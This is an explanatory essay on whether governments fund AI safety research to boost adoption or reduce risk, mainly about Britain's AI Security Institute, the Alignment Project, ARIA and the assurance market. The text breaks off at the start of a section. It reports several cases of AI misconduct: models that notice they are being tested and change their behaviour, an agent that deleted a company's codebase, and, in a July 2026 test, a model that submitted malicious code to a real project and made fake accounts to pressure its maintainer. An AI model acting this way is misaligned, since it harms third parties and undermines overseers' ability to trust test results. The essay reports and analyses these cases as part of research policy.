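# Why governments fund AI safety research: increasing adoption or reducing risk

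## Two reasons for funding AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, whether through a fault in the system, misuse, or loss of human control. Much of it concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can write, program and answer questions, and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. "Frontier AI" means the most capable of these models at a given time. The companies that build them do a good deal of safety research themselves. Governments also fund it through university grants, contracts with firms and, since 2023, national institutes that test new models.

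The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) gives the standard economic argument for public funding in the United States: federal research should take on challenges that "other sectors will not address on their own". This argument justifies spending public money where private money won't go, but it doesn't settle what the spending should achieve. Governments have given two main goals for funding AI safety research, which are to increase AI adoption and to reduce risk.

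The adoption rationale is the argument that safety research deserves public money because it leads more people, firms or agencies to use AI. On this view, doctors won't use a note-taking tool if they can't tell how often it invents a diagnosis, but they will once research has measured and reduced its error rate. The risk rationale is the argument that safety research deserves public money because it makes severe harm from AI less likely. Such harm could occur if a model helped someone make a pathogen or evaded the people supervising it. By this argument, research that prevents such harm is worth funding even if it doesn't increase AI use.

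Officials also justify safety research on security grounds, saying it protects the nation from hostile states, criminals and unreliable military systems. This reason overlaps with both reducing risk and increasing adoption. Work that stops a model from helping criminals break into a power grid also makes severe harm less likely, while work that makes a battlefield image-recognition system dependable also gets soldiers to use it. Engineers use the word "security" more narrowly. The National Science and Technology Council took "security" to mean monitoring a system's integrity and "safety" to mean guarding against new harm from the system. So a grant for "AI security" may fund work on tampered training data that has little to do with national defence.

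### What the money buys

Six terms cover most of the research that governments fund under these headings. Researchers don't agree on the definitions, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges in its glossary. But this agenda, which more than 100 contributors helped prepare, is a good guide to current usage.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how reliably it does it, or how it tends to behave. In a driving test, similarly, an examiner watches a learner for half an hour and infers how that person will drive alone. But learners drive more carefully with an examiner in the car, and AI evaluations have a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that some frontier models can now recognise a test and change their behaviour accordingly. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, declined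 to treat its results on Anthropic's model Claude 4.6 as reliable evidence of how well the model was aligned, because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test.

Alignment, the property those testers wanted, is also the name of a research area concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A chatbot that praises a hopeless business plan falls short of this. Its developers didn't intend it to flatter users, but they rewarded answers that users approved of, and users approve of praise. Since scientists still can't establish what "goals" a model has, if it has any, most alignment research deals only with behaviour.

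Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour, often by examining its internal workings. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, the applicant would like to know whether income or postcode made the difference. An interpretability researcher tries to find out from the calculations inside the model. This is hard with frontier models. Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear whether the newer techniques work better in practice than simpler ones, though some developers already use the newer techniques to supplement other tests.

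Robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended under unusual inputs or deliberate attack. A car-park camera that reads clean number plates perfectly may fail on a muddy one (an unusual input), or on one whose owner has turned a 3 into an 8 with black tape (an attack). The usual attack on a chatbot is a "jailbreak", a request worded to get past its safeguards. One competition in 2025 collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems in commercial use.

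AI control is research on keeping an AI system within set limits even if its aims cannot be trusted. Shops do something similar when they give new cashiers a key to the till but not to the safe. The method matters most for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks and act on other software. In July 2025, one such agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. A control researcher would ask why the agent had the power to do so, regardless of its intentions.

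Finally, assurance is testing, auditing and certification that give buyers, users or regulators evidence about an AI system, much as an independent mechanic's inspection does for someone buying a used car. The UK Government's *Introduction to AI assurance* says the term came from accountancy. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) defines assurance as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate" how trustworthy a system is. A laboratory can run an evaluation and learn from it without telling anyone, but assurance serves its purpose only if the evidence reaches a buyer, user or regulator. British officials therefore justify assurance in terms of adoption, saying that it builds confidence in AI, which in turn supports economic growth.

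### Early official statements

The adoption argument is decades old. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that "society will reject autonomous agents" unless their makers had a credible way to make them safe, a line that Bengio and colleagues still quote. The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, made the argument more fully than most governments.

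The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which set out policy options before the Commission proposed a law, has a "twin objective" of promoting the uptake of AI and addressing the risks of certain uses. It calls trustworthiness "a prerequisite" for the uptake of AI and lists lack of trust as a main factor holding AI back, alongside shortages of investment and skills. It argues that clear European rules would build trust among consumers and businesses and "therefore speed up the uptake" of AI.

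The Commission's argument depends heavily on that "therefore", but the Commission offered no survey or experiment to support it. The argument also combines two different mechanisms. Citizens fear that they will be powerless against an automated decision, which is a matter of trust. Companies worry about legal uncertainty, and a manager may trust a product completely and still not buy it because nobody can say who pays when it goes wrong. Rules might well resolve that uncertainty, but a government that uses the Commission's argument to justify research grants has to show that research would too.

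The Commission was concerned mostly with harms from ordinary products and public services. It described a self-driving car that misidentifies an object in the road, facial-analysis programs that make far more errors with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, and a children's smartwatch so poorly secured that a stranger could use it to reach the child. It excluded military uses from the paper.

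Four years later the adoption rationale entered EU law. *Article 1* of the AI Act, as the European Commission reproduces it, defines the law's purpose as improving the internal market and promoting "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Legislators thus made uptake an aim in its own right. Listing the market first doesn't necessarily mean they valued it above protection, because the Union's power to make such rules rests largely on its responsibility for the single market, and the protections still bind companies. In June 2026 the European Parliament announced in *AI Act* (2026) that its members had approved measures to make compliance simpler while keeping the law's main provisions.

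*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) is the founding text for the risk rationale. Representatives of 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed it at a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It states that the most capable general-purpose models, and some specialised models that could cause comparable harm, have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

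The governments' argument for funding research was about reducing risk and didn't depend on increasing adoption. Nobody fully understands what frontier AI models can do, so their capabilities are hard to predict. People might misuse the models deliberately, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, or operators might lose control of them because their behaviour didn't match human intent. Investment was speeding up, which made it urgent to understand these dangers, so the governments resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety.

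But the same governments also welcomed efforts "to foster public trust and confidence in AI systems", so that AI could fulfil its potential. Official texts that give only one reason are hard to find. British ministers set up a national institute that month with the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. In the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), they also promised that its work would "pave the way for increased adoption". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence in a series that the Bletchley governments had asked for, also gives both reasons in its forewords. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs it, explains in one foreword that the new edition concentrates on risks arising at the frontier. On the next page a British minister, Kanishka Narayan, recommends the effort because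 it will "build trust, enable adoption" and bring prosperity.

The American plan of May 2023 is more revealing because it also names research topics. In a two-page chapter on safety and security, the National Science and Technology Council warned that uncertainty about whether AI systems are safe "will stymie AI adoption". It also listed "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most mental work. But the chapter offers far more specific projects to fund for building safe systems in general than for reducing long-term risks. For the former, the Council suggested mathematical proofs of how a program will behave, new programming languages, and ways of testing a large system part by part. It said that existential and other long-term risks were hard to quantify and needed more research.

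Bengio and colleagues suggest in the Singapore agenda that it often doesn't matter whether a government's main reason is adoption or risk, because both can lead to safer AI. They describe doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents as a leading obstacle to adoption, and so consider progress on these problems "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". They add that a few notorious accidents anywhere in the world could put people off AI everywhere, which would give even a government that cares only about growth a reason to prevent disasters.

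This is a fair point, but it has limits. Customers notice when a chatbot gets refunds wrong, but not when there is a small chance that the same model could help a stranger build a weapon. Since the victims would mostly be other people, customers also have little reason to hold out for a safer product. A reassuring certificate might even raise trust without making the product any safer. The American planners wrote of the need to "calibrate trust", which is a more demanding aim than raising it because it requires people to trust a bad system less.

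### Five questions for every programme

Both reasons often appear in the same document, so readers need a way to tell which one shapes the spending. Five questions help, and they apply equally to a grant scheme, a testing centre and a national strategy.

1. What chain of cause and effect does the government state? "Safety is good for growth" is a slogan. "Hospitals avoid this software because they can't check its error rate, and the project will publish error rates" is a chain, and somebody could go and ask the hospitals. In risk arguments the weak link tends to come at the end. A laboratory discovers that a model can do something dangerous, and then who does what about it?

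2. Who is the intended beneficiary? It might be the firms that sell AI, the firms that buy it, the armed forces, or members of the public who never chose to deal with an AI system at all. People who will never use the product fit awkwardly into the adoption rationale.

3. Which systems does the programme study? The Commission illustrated its concern for safety with a self-driving car. Bengio and colleagues put self-driving cars outside the scope of their agenda, because a car's software does one job and they were interested in general-purpose systems. Both documents are about "AI safety", and a government could spend generously on the first kind without touching the second.

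4. How do the funders measure success? Adoption leaves traces that an official can count, such as users and sales. A catastrophe that didn't happen leaves none, so risk programmes have to count something nearer to hand, perhaps flaws that researchers found and developers then fixed. In either case the figure that matters is additionality, the part of the result that would not have happened without the public money. Firms adopt AI every year for reasons that have nothing to do with safety research.

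5. What happens if a finding argues against deployment? Under the adoption rationale, "do not use this" looks like a disappointing return on the grant, although a defender could reply that weeding out bad products protects the market for good ones. Under the risk rationale it may be the most valuable result of all, provided that somebody has the authority to act on it. The UK Government, for one, stated at the outset that its institute would not hold responsibility for decisions about release.

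### Where to look for the answers

Press releases are a poor place to start when working out why a government funds AI safety research. Governments write them for investors, voters, researchers and foreign governments all at once, and can easily mention both growth and catastrophe to satisfy everyone. They also tend to publish them before any of the work has been done. The Bletchley Declaration reveals little for a similar reason, since Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia, India and Singapore all agreed to it, and shared wording can't explain why their programmes differ.

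Calls for proposals and budgets are better evidence. In a call, the funder states which topics qualify and how reviewers will score applications, and applicants have to write to that specification. In a budget, officials who have been vague about priorities have to choose, because money spent on one project can't be spent on another. The list of grants then shows what they funded.

In a hypothetical case, a minister launches a £20 million fund to "keep humanity safe from advanced AI". The call for proposals is for tools that small firms can use to check their customer-service chatbots. Most of the budget goes to trials with retailers, and only one grant is for research on deception in frontier models. A reader would conclude from the announcement alone that the fund was meant to reduce risk, but from the grants alone that it was meant to increase adoption. This doesn't mean that the minister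 lied. Officials in an economics department may have drafted the call, or the fund may have received very few good proposals on frontier models.

Grant lists can also mislead. Applicants describe their existing interests in whatever language is likely to win funding, project titles are often opaque, and secret military or intelligence work won't appear. Many projects fit more than one reason. A better defence against jailbreaks, for example, is useful both to a bank that wants to put a chatbot on its website and to an official who worries about biological weapons. Spending is evidence of a government's priorities, but it doesn't show what its ministers privately believe.

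The cases are the same six countries, because for each we can find both a stated reason for funding safety research, in a document such as Canada's AI for All strategy, and some funded work to compare with it. This selection leaves out governments that fund safety research without explaining why and governments that give reasons but publish no projects, so we can't infer from these six how common either rationale is worldwide.

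## Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alignment Project

Britain is the clearest example of a government funding AI safety research to reduce risk. In 2023 ministers put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable AI models, and that November they turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, or AISI. The institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests powerful models, including some unreleased ones, and gives grants to outside researchers. In the 2025 spending review the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pledged £240 million for the institute, according to the legal news service Out-Law News.

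In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. Ministers announced in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that AISI would gain a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. AISI would also work with military scientists and the national security agencies. Ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

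In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) presented the new name as a better description of priorities the team had always had. If that is right, the renaming added a team and dropped little actual work. Kyle added that a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge would support work on bias, while the department's work on assurance would help the economy adopt AI safely. So AISI kept working on the most serious risks, and adoption was mainly a job for others in the department, although ministers still promised in the press release that a "revitalised" institute would drive uptake.

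AISI remained interested in AI systems that escape human control, although the word "security" in its name might suggest otherwise. Kyle warned Parliament that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and five months later AISI launched a large grant programme on loss of control.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project began on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. The AI Security Institute says on its website that it set up the fund because developers may build systems more powerful than any that exist today, and current methods of training and controlling AI probably won't be good enough for them. It says small experiments already show signs that advanced AI could act unpredictably or undermine the objectives people give it. Without better methods, it warns, people could end up with systems they can't fully understand or control, which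 would threaten safety worldwide.

This rationale is almost entirely about reducing risk. Its first and last steps are the weakest, because small experiments are uncertain evidence about systems that nobody has built, and AISI can't make a company use what the researchers discover.

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* turned this reasoning into a specification for research to reduce "safety and security risks from misaligned systems". It gave applicants two priority questions: how to stop AI systems from endangering "our collective security" even when they attempt to (AI control), and how to design systems that don't make the attempt (alignment).

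The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* divides the work into 11 areas:

- cryptography and the theory of information
- computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve
- game theory and economics
- methods based on probability
- learning theory, the mathematics of how systems learn from data
- tests and guarantees for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it
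- cognitive science
- interpretability
- benchmark design and evaluation
- post-training and elicitation, which means adjusting a model after its main training and drawing out what it can do
- AI control

The 11 research areas are listed roughly from most theoretical to most experimental. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says that staff deliberately chose areas they thought AI safety researchers underrated. Complexity theory is relevant because people will have to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for them to check. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Complexity theorists can study which questions a weak judge could settle correctly by watching two much stronger debaters, and under what assumptions. None of the 11 areas is an industry, such as banking or health care.

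### Who pays, and who chose the projects

Most grants were to be between £50,000 and £1 million. The first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, the AI developer Anthropic, the charitable funder Schmidt Sciences and British public bodies. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* also promised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon and private investment in commercial ideas.

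Even £15 million was a lot for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* converted the sum to $20 million and compared it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Open Philanthropy was the largest charitable funder in the area and Transformer's own main funder.

By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million. The new partners included OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the £12 million increase, so part of the fund is private money.

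Companies that build frontier AI are thus helping to pay for research into whether it is safe. OpenAI argued that outside researchers should explore ideas that might matter if the methods now dominant in large companies stop working. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it stated that its money would not influence the selection process and would fund more of the proposals that experts had already vetted. If so, the gift supported projects that would otherwise have missed out in that round. However, AISI's guidance allowed each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria, which gives a company some room to favour research it likes.

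The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those teams improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won funding, about one in 13 applications.

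### The first grants

AISI, universities and partner organisations have described at least ten of the projects in some detail. AISI chose three to illustrate the range. *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* (Stanford MS&E) covers two more, and *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four that Canada's programme funded as part of the coalition. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, described the tenth. The table sorts the projects by research area, although several fit more than one.

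| Research area | Project leaders | What they are studying | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and game theory | Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | Rules and incentives for AI systems in use | AI Security Institute |
| Economics and game theory | Zhijing Jin | Provable guarantees when several AI agents work together | Brooks |
| Learning theory and training | Benjamin Van Roy | How training can produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk | Stanford MS&E |
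| Learning theory and training | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Making the results of training more predictable | AI Security Institute |
| Learning theory and training | Yonatan Kahn | How AI learns, using simulated physics data whose true structure is known | Brooks |
| Human preferences | John Duchi | What data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | Stanford MS&E |
| Post-training | Linglong Kong | Whether corrective training can be trusted to remove bad behaviour | Brooks |
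| Evaluation | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | Models that can tell when they are in a test | ELLIS Institute |
| Evaluation | Bei Jiang | Measuring very rare failures | Brooks |
| Design of safer systems | LawZero | An AI system with less tendency to pursue goals | AI Security Institute |

Jiang's project deals with failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch reliably. If a tester sends a chatbot 10,000 different requests and sees no dangerous answers, a standard statistical rule lets the tester be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about three in 10,000. If the real rate is one in a million, the tester will almost certainly see no failures, but a service that handles 100 million requests a day will still fail about 100 times a day. Jiang plans to borrow methods from other fields that deal with rare events. Amii (2026), the Alberta institute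 where Jiang works, notes that AI researchers have made little use of these methods.

The German team is studying models that recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. When this happens, even a large number of good answers in tests can be poor evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. The grant pays five researchers to work on the problem full time for two years. They intend to publish methods for measuring and reducing test awareness, so that others can check whether a model that behaves well in tests would also do so outside them.

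LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a "Scientist AI" in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The developers train the checking component to have as little agency as possible, on the theory that a system that doesn't pursue goals has less reason to deceive people. Another component tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it. A sceptic would ask whether the written exchange reflects the calculations that produce the answer. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and AISI didn't explain in its announcement of the grants how it handled that overlap.

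Silverstein and Ganguli's grant shows how hard it can be to separate safety from performance. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting millions or billions of numbers, and many different combinations may give equally good scores. Engineers can't easily predict which one training will produce. The Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which they hope will let them steer models towards safer solutions. They will also test whether a technical change can speed up training and improve performance. If it does, commercial developers will have a reason to adopt the method, but a grant meant to reduce risk may also help them build more powerful models sooner.

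All ten projects study how AI systems learn, behave or respond to incentives, and none is a trial in a hospital or a bank. This matches the call for proposals well, but ten publicised projects are a poor basis for estimating how AISI divided the money among all 60.

Ministers and AISI both said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer, but it has not opened. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. AISI gave no reason. It may have decided to spend the same money differently, or the work may have become a lower priority, but the later increase in AISI's budget is evidence against a simple decline in support.

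### What ministers said about the same fund

When ministers launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, their press release included an argument that was not in the guidance for applicants, that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption - trust" and that the fund would support AI "that can be deployed with confidence". In the same release, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warned that misaligned systems could act "in ways beyond our ability to control". Kyle spoke of protecting the public from the most serious risks, and then of growth, public services and skilled jobs.

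The adoption argument was more prominent seven months later. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on". Ministers said adoption would bring benefits such as shorter waits for medical scans.

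Neither press release included evidence that patients, doctors or managers would use more AI because of this research. A radiologist who doubts a scan-reading program wants to know how often it misses a tumour, and Van Roy's mathematical model of catastrophic misalignment won't provide that figure. The model might eventually help to make a much more capable system trustworthy, which would fit the ministers' mention of "long-term adoption".

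The guidance is also better evidence of what AISI rewarded. Reviewers judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. The criterion closest to adoption was "actionable", under which reviewers could consider how well the research met the needs of industry or regulators for developing and deploying AI safely. An application could therefore succeed without addressing the ministers' argument about adoption. Funded researchers report on agreed milestones, and AISI checks at the end of the project whether they achieved the agreed outcomes. They don't have to show that anyone used more AI.

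### The Challenge Fund

The announcement and the call differ less for the Challenge Fund, a £5 million scheme that AISI opened in March 2025. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported that the fund was meant to support research on subjects such as AI misuse, raise public confidence and so increase adoption across the economy. Feryal Clark, then AI minister, said the research would protect critical infrastructure while "removing barriers to adoption". The accompanying statement by AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, covered misuse, human oversight of autonomous systems and other urgent risks, but didn't mention adoption.

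AISI offered between £50,000 and £200,000 per project and had enough money for 25 grants at the maximum. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* said that AI was entering financial markets, health care and energy grids, where a failure or an attack could cause widespread disruption. AISI also wanted ways to stop people from bypassing a model's safeguards. These arguments are about risk, but they concern systems that firms and public services are already installing, so the research could plausibly reassure buyers. An electricity company might well delay an AI project until it knew that an attacker couldn't manipulate the system.

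Applicants also had to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Alignment Project's assessment criteria have no such explicit test of additionality. The test is hard to apply because every applicant has an incentive to say that the work depends on the grant, but reviewers at least have to consider whether it does.

AISI's earlier Systemic Safety Grants had a similar mixture of aims. In *Strengthening AI resilience*, AISI announced 20 awards of up to £200,000, chosen from more than 300 applications, for research on protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. The aim was to make society more resilient to risks related to AI "so its benefits can be fully realised". These grants can combine adoption and protection more easily than the Alignment Project can because they fund research on AI in the places where people use it.

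### Safeguarded AI

Another public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds ambitious research with a high chance of failure. It has backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's total. When ARIA started the programme in 2024, it wanted to develop AI with quantitative safety guarantees. Such a guarantee would be a proof that, under stated assumptions, the probability of a particular harm stays below a particular number, whereas testing can show only that a system worked in the cases someone tried.

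ARIA's *Funded projects* sets out the parts that such a proof needs. Researchers first write a "world model", a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the AI will operate. They then write a specification of what must or must not happen there. The AI system that makes the decisions is the controller. Finally, a "proof certificate" gives an argument, which a computer can check efficiently, that the controller meets the specification in that world model. For an electricity grid, the specification might be that the chance of the AI causing a blackout in any year is below one in 100,000:

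P(blackout in a year | controller, world model) < 0.00001

The proof is only as reliable as the world model. If the model leaves out floods, a flood could still cause a blackout even if the proof is mathematically correct. ARIA's theorists are therefore developing ways to represent different kinds of uncertainty and to make models cautious by including more possibilities than will really occur. This makes the guarantee safer but harder to obtain, because the controller has to cope with all of those possibilities.

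ARIA has a separate strand for applications to critical computer systems and "cyber-physical" systems, where software controls physical equipment, as in a power station. It is also accepting proposals for a cybersecurity track.

The programme used to treat AI mainly as something that needed guarantees, and it now also treats AI as a tool for providing guarantees about other systems. ARIA originally asked its theorists for languages in which people could write specifications and later verify AI systems against them. The programme's stated aim is now to show that "fleets of AI agents" can model and verify critical systems, which would make society more resilient. The two aims share much of the same mathematics, but the newer one is closer to the security rationale, since it would protect infrastructure from attackers even if nobody worried about misaligned AI. At least seven of the theory projects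 have closed, including Learning-Theoretic AI Safety, though some may simply have finished. At least 11 others remain active.

### The July 2026 test incident

AISI's own evaluations can produce results that don't increase public confidence. In July 2026, its staff were testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

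Its researchers then replayed the scenario with variations. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A developer who relied on a model's answers to ethical questions would have missed the problem. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use. The German grant on test awareness addresses this uncertainty.

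If the goal is to reduce risk, this is valuable evidence, because developers and officials can act on it before a similar model does real damage. Anthropic published its own assessment and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The incident also showed a danger of this kind of research, since AISI's test put a stranger's software at risk.

### The October 2026 budget

Later that month the government announced more money for AISI. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the announcement to growing public concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the whole package at around £600 million, while *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put it at more than £700 million on Budget day, 28 October.

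HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four main items under the heading of AI security, worth £415 million in total:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
- £120 million more for AISI
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure and the wider economy
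- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" that will use AI agents to improve cyber defences

Only the AISI money is mainly for studying AI models. The other £295 million is for defending the country against biological threats and cyberattacks, largely using AI. That spending could make severe harm less likely, and much of it would be worthwhile even if some of the threats had nothing to do with AI. But it won't show whether a frontier model is trustworthy, so a headline about hundreds of millions for AI security overstates how much the government is adding to AI safety research.

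The Treasury justified the four items together by saying they would help Britain manage threats, give investors "confidence to build here" and "drive adoption across businesses and public services". It justified the AISI money more narrowly, saying the institute would test new systems, improve scientific understanding of their capabilities and risks, and develop technical standards "to ensure risks are mitigated". Setting standards is the task most directly connected to adoption, because a company choosing an AI product could ask whether the product meets them.

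## Britain's action plan and the market for AI assurance

Companies that test AI products for paying customers could benefit from the technical standards that the Treasury wants from AISI. British ministers have been trying to build up an industry of such companies, mostly to increase adoption. They have done this through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the same ministry through which they expanded AISI during those years.

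The policy's main statement is DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which Peter Kyle commissioned from the technology investor Matt Clifford. Most of its 50 recommendations concern computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. In a short section on regulation, safety and assurance, Clifford argued that good rules and testing tools "can fuel fast, wide and safe development and adoption of AI". As evidence, he cited the growth of Britain's cybersecurity industry and the success of financial start-ups in "sandboxes", where a regulator lets firms try out products under supervision. Neither example shows that testing a technology led customers to buy more of it.

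Clifford also wrote that the government must protect people from the most significant risks of AI, and recommended more support for AISI, partly because its work gave Britain international influence. His recommendation on assurance, however, was meant "to increase trust and adoption". He wanted ministers to fund new testing tools, partly by expanding AISI's systemic safety grants, and to build government-backed tools that check whether AI systems perform as claimed.

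A few lines earlier, Clifford suggested a different way to speed up adoption. If regulators proved too cautious, ministers could consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance", which could license trials of AI products that existing sector rules would block. A government that only wanted more AI use could do this and fund no safety research. Ministers instead presented increasing adoption and reducing risk as compatible. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) says that rules which address risks and support innovation "will drive AI trust and adoption across the economy".

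### What the government delivered in a year

In a one-year review, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), DSIT reported that it had met 38 of the 50 commitments. It called safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth" and listed what it had done to bring this about:

- the £240 million that Reeves had pledged to AISI, which by then had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models
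- an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund
- a roadmap for the assurance industry and a new Centre for AI Measurement
- two funds, worth £12.5 million together, to help regulators deal with AI and other new technology

AISI's funding is about 22 times the size of the assurance fund, so even in a document about growth, most of the safety money went to the institute whose main job is reducing risk.

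The list consists of budgets and new bodies, and DSIT didn't try to show that anyone used more AI because of them. The review does report that AI now assists with a third of the NHS's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, but DSIT credited that to the AI Diagnostic Fund, which had given hospital imaging networks £21 million to roll out the tools. The hospitals would have wanted evidence that the tools worked, but they also had money to buy them, and it's hard to say how much the evidence and the money each contributed.

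### How the market should work

In theory, an assurance market works when a company that sells an AI tool pays an independent firm to test it. A buyer who couldn't have run the test relies on the result and buys with more confidence. Rival suppliers notice and pay for tests of their own. In practice, the buyer sometimes pays, and many developers test their own tools.

*Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a study that DSIT commissioned from Frontier Economics, identifies four barriers that help explain why a promising business needs public money. Sellers know more about their products' faults than buyers do, so a careful firm struggles to stand out from a careless one. Firms also buy fewer audits than would be best for everyone, because a good audit helps people who didn't pay for it, such as the patients of a hospital that uses the product. The other two barriers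 are uncertainty about the AI market and poor coordination, for example when every firm waits for the others to settle on a standard.

DSIT studied demand for AI assurance in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), using a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 30 interviews, and focus groups of 35 members of the public. Only 44% of the business leaders surveyed felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with British rules. Most organisations that bought assurance did so to protect their reputations. Members of the public often didn't want the details of a test and looked instead for a familiar brand, a recommendation or a certification mark.

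DSIT concluded that shortcuts such as certification marks "can be an effective way to build trust". A mark helps buyers only if somebody competent has checked what it means. DSIT also relied on what people said about their attitudes and didn't observe what they bought. An experiment that offered similar buyers the same tool with and without a certificate would have given much better evidence that assurance increases adoption.

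### The £6.5 billion forecast

In November 2024 ministers announced that the British assurance market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035. The figure is for gross value added, which is roughly what firms' output is worth minus what they spend on supplies. Frontier Economics estimated the current figure at £1.01 billion and assumed that the market would keep growing at about the rate of the previous five years. If 2024 is the starting point, the implied annual growth rate, g, comes from:

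1.01 × (1 + g)^11 = 6.53

This gives growth of about 18.5% a year. The projected size of the market depends heavily on that rate. At 10% it would reach £2.9 billion, and at 25% nearly £12 billion. Eleven years is a long time to extend a trend in an industry this young. A 2023 government study found just 17 specialised assurance companies, and DSIT counted 84 the following year.

Ministers also made the forecast sound more like a return on policy than it was. The UK government's press release, *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*, accompanied new support for businesses, and Kyle wrote that the market could pass £6.5 billion "if action is taken". But Frontier Economics expected the market to reach that figure "even if many of the current market barriers persist". The forecast was therefore close to a prediction of what would happen anyway, and doesn't show how much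 the policy would add. Ministers later used a figure of £18.8 billion, which depends on Britain removing barriers to widespread AI adoption. The market would have to grow by about 30% a year to reach it.

More fundamentally, the size of this market does not show that assurance increases adoption. DSIT itself described assurance as a "derivative product", meaning that firms buy more assurance when they use more AI. The industry could therefore grow sixfold without leading any more firms to use AI. Its size does not measure safety either, since the total includes whatever firms pay for worthless audits.

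The £1.01 billion total also includes more than independent testing. Of the 524 firms that DSIT counted, 84 were specialists, which accounted for about £360 million of the total. The rest were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified companies and 33 adopters with in-house services.

### The roadmap and its fund

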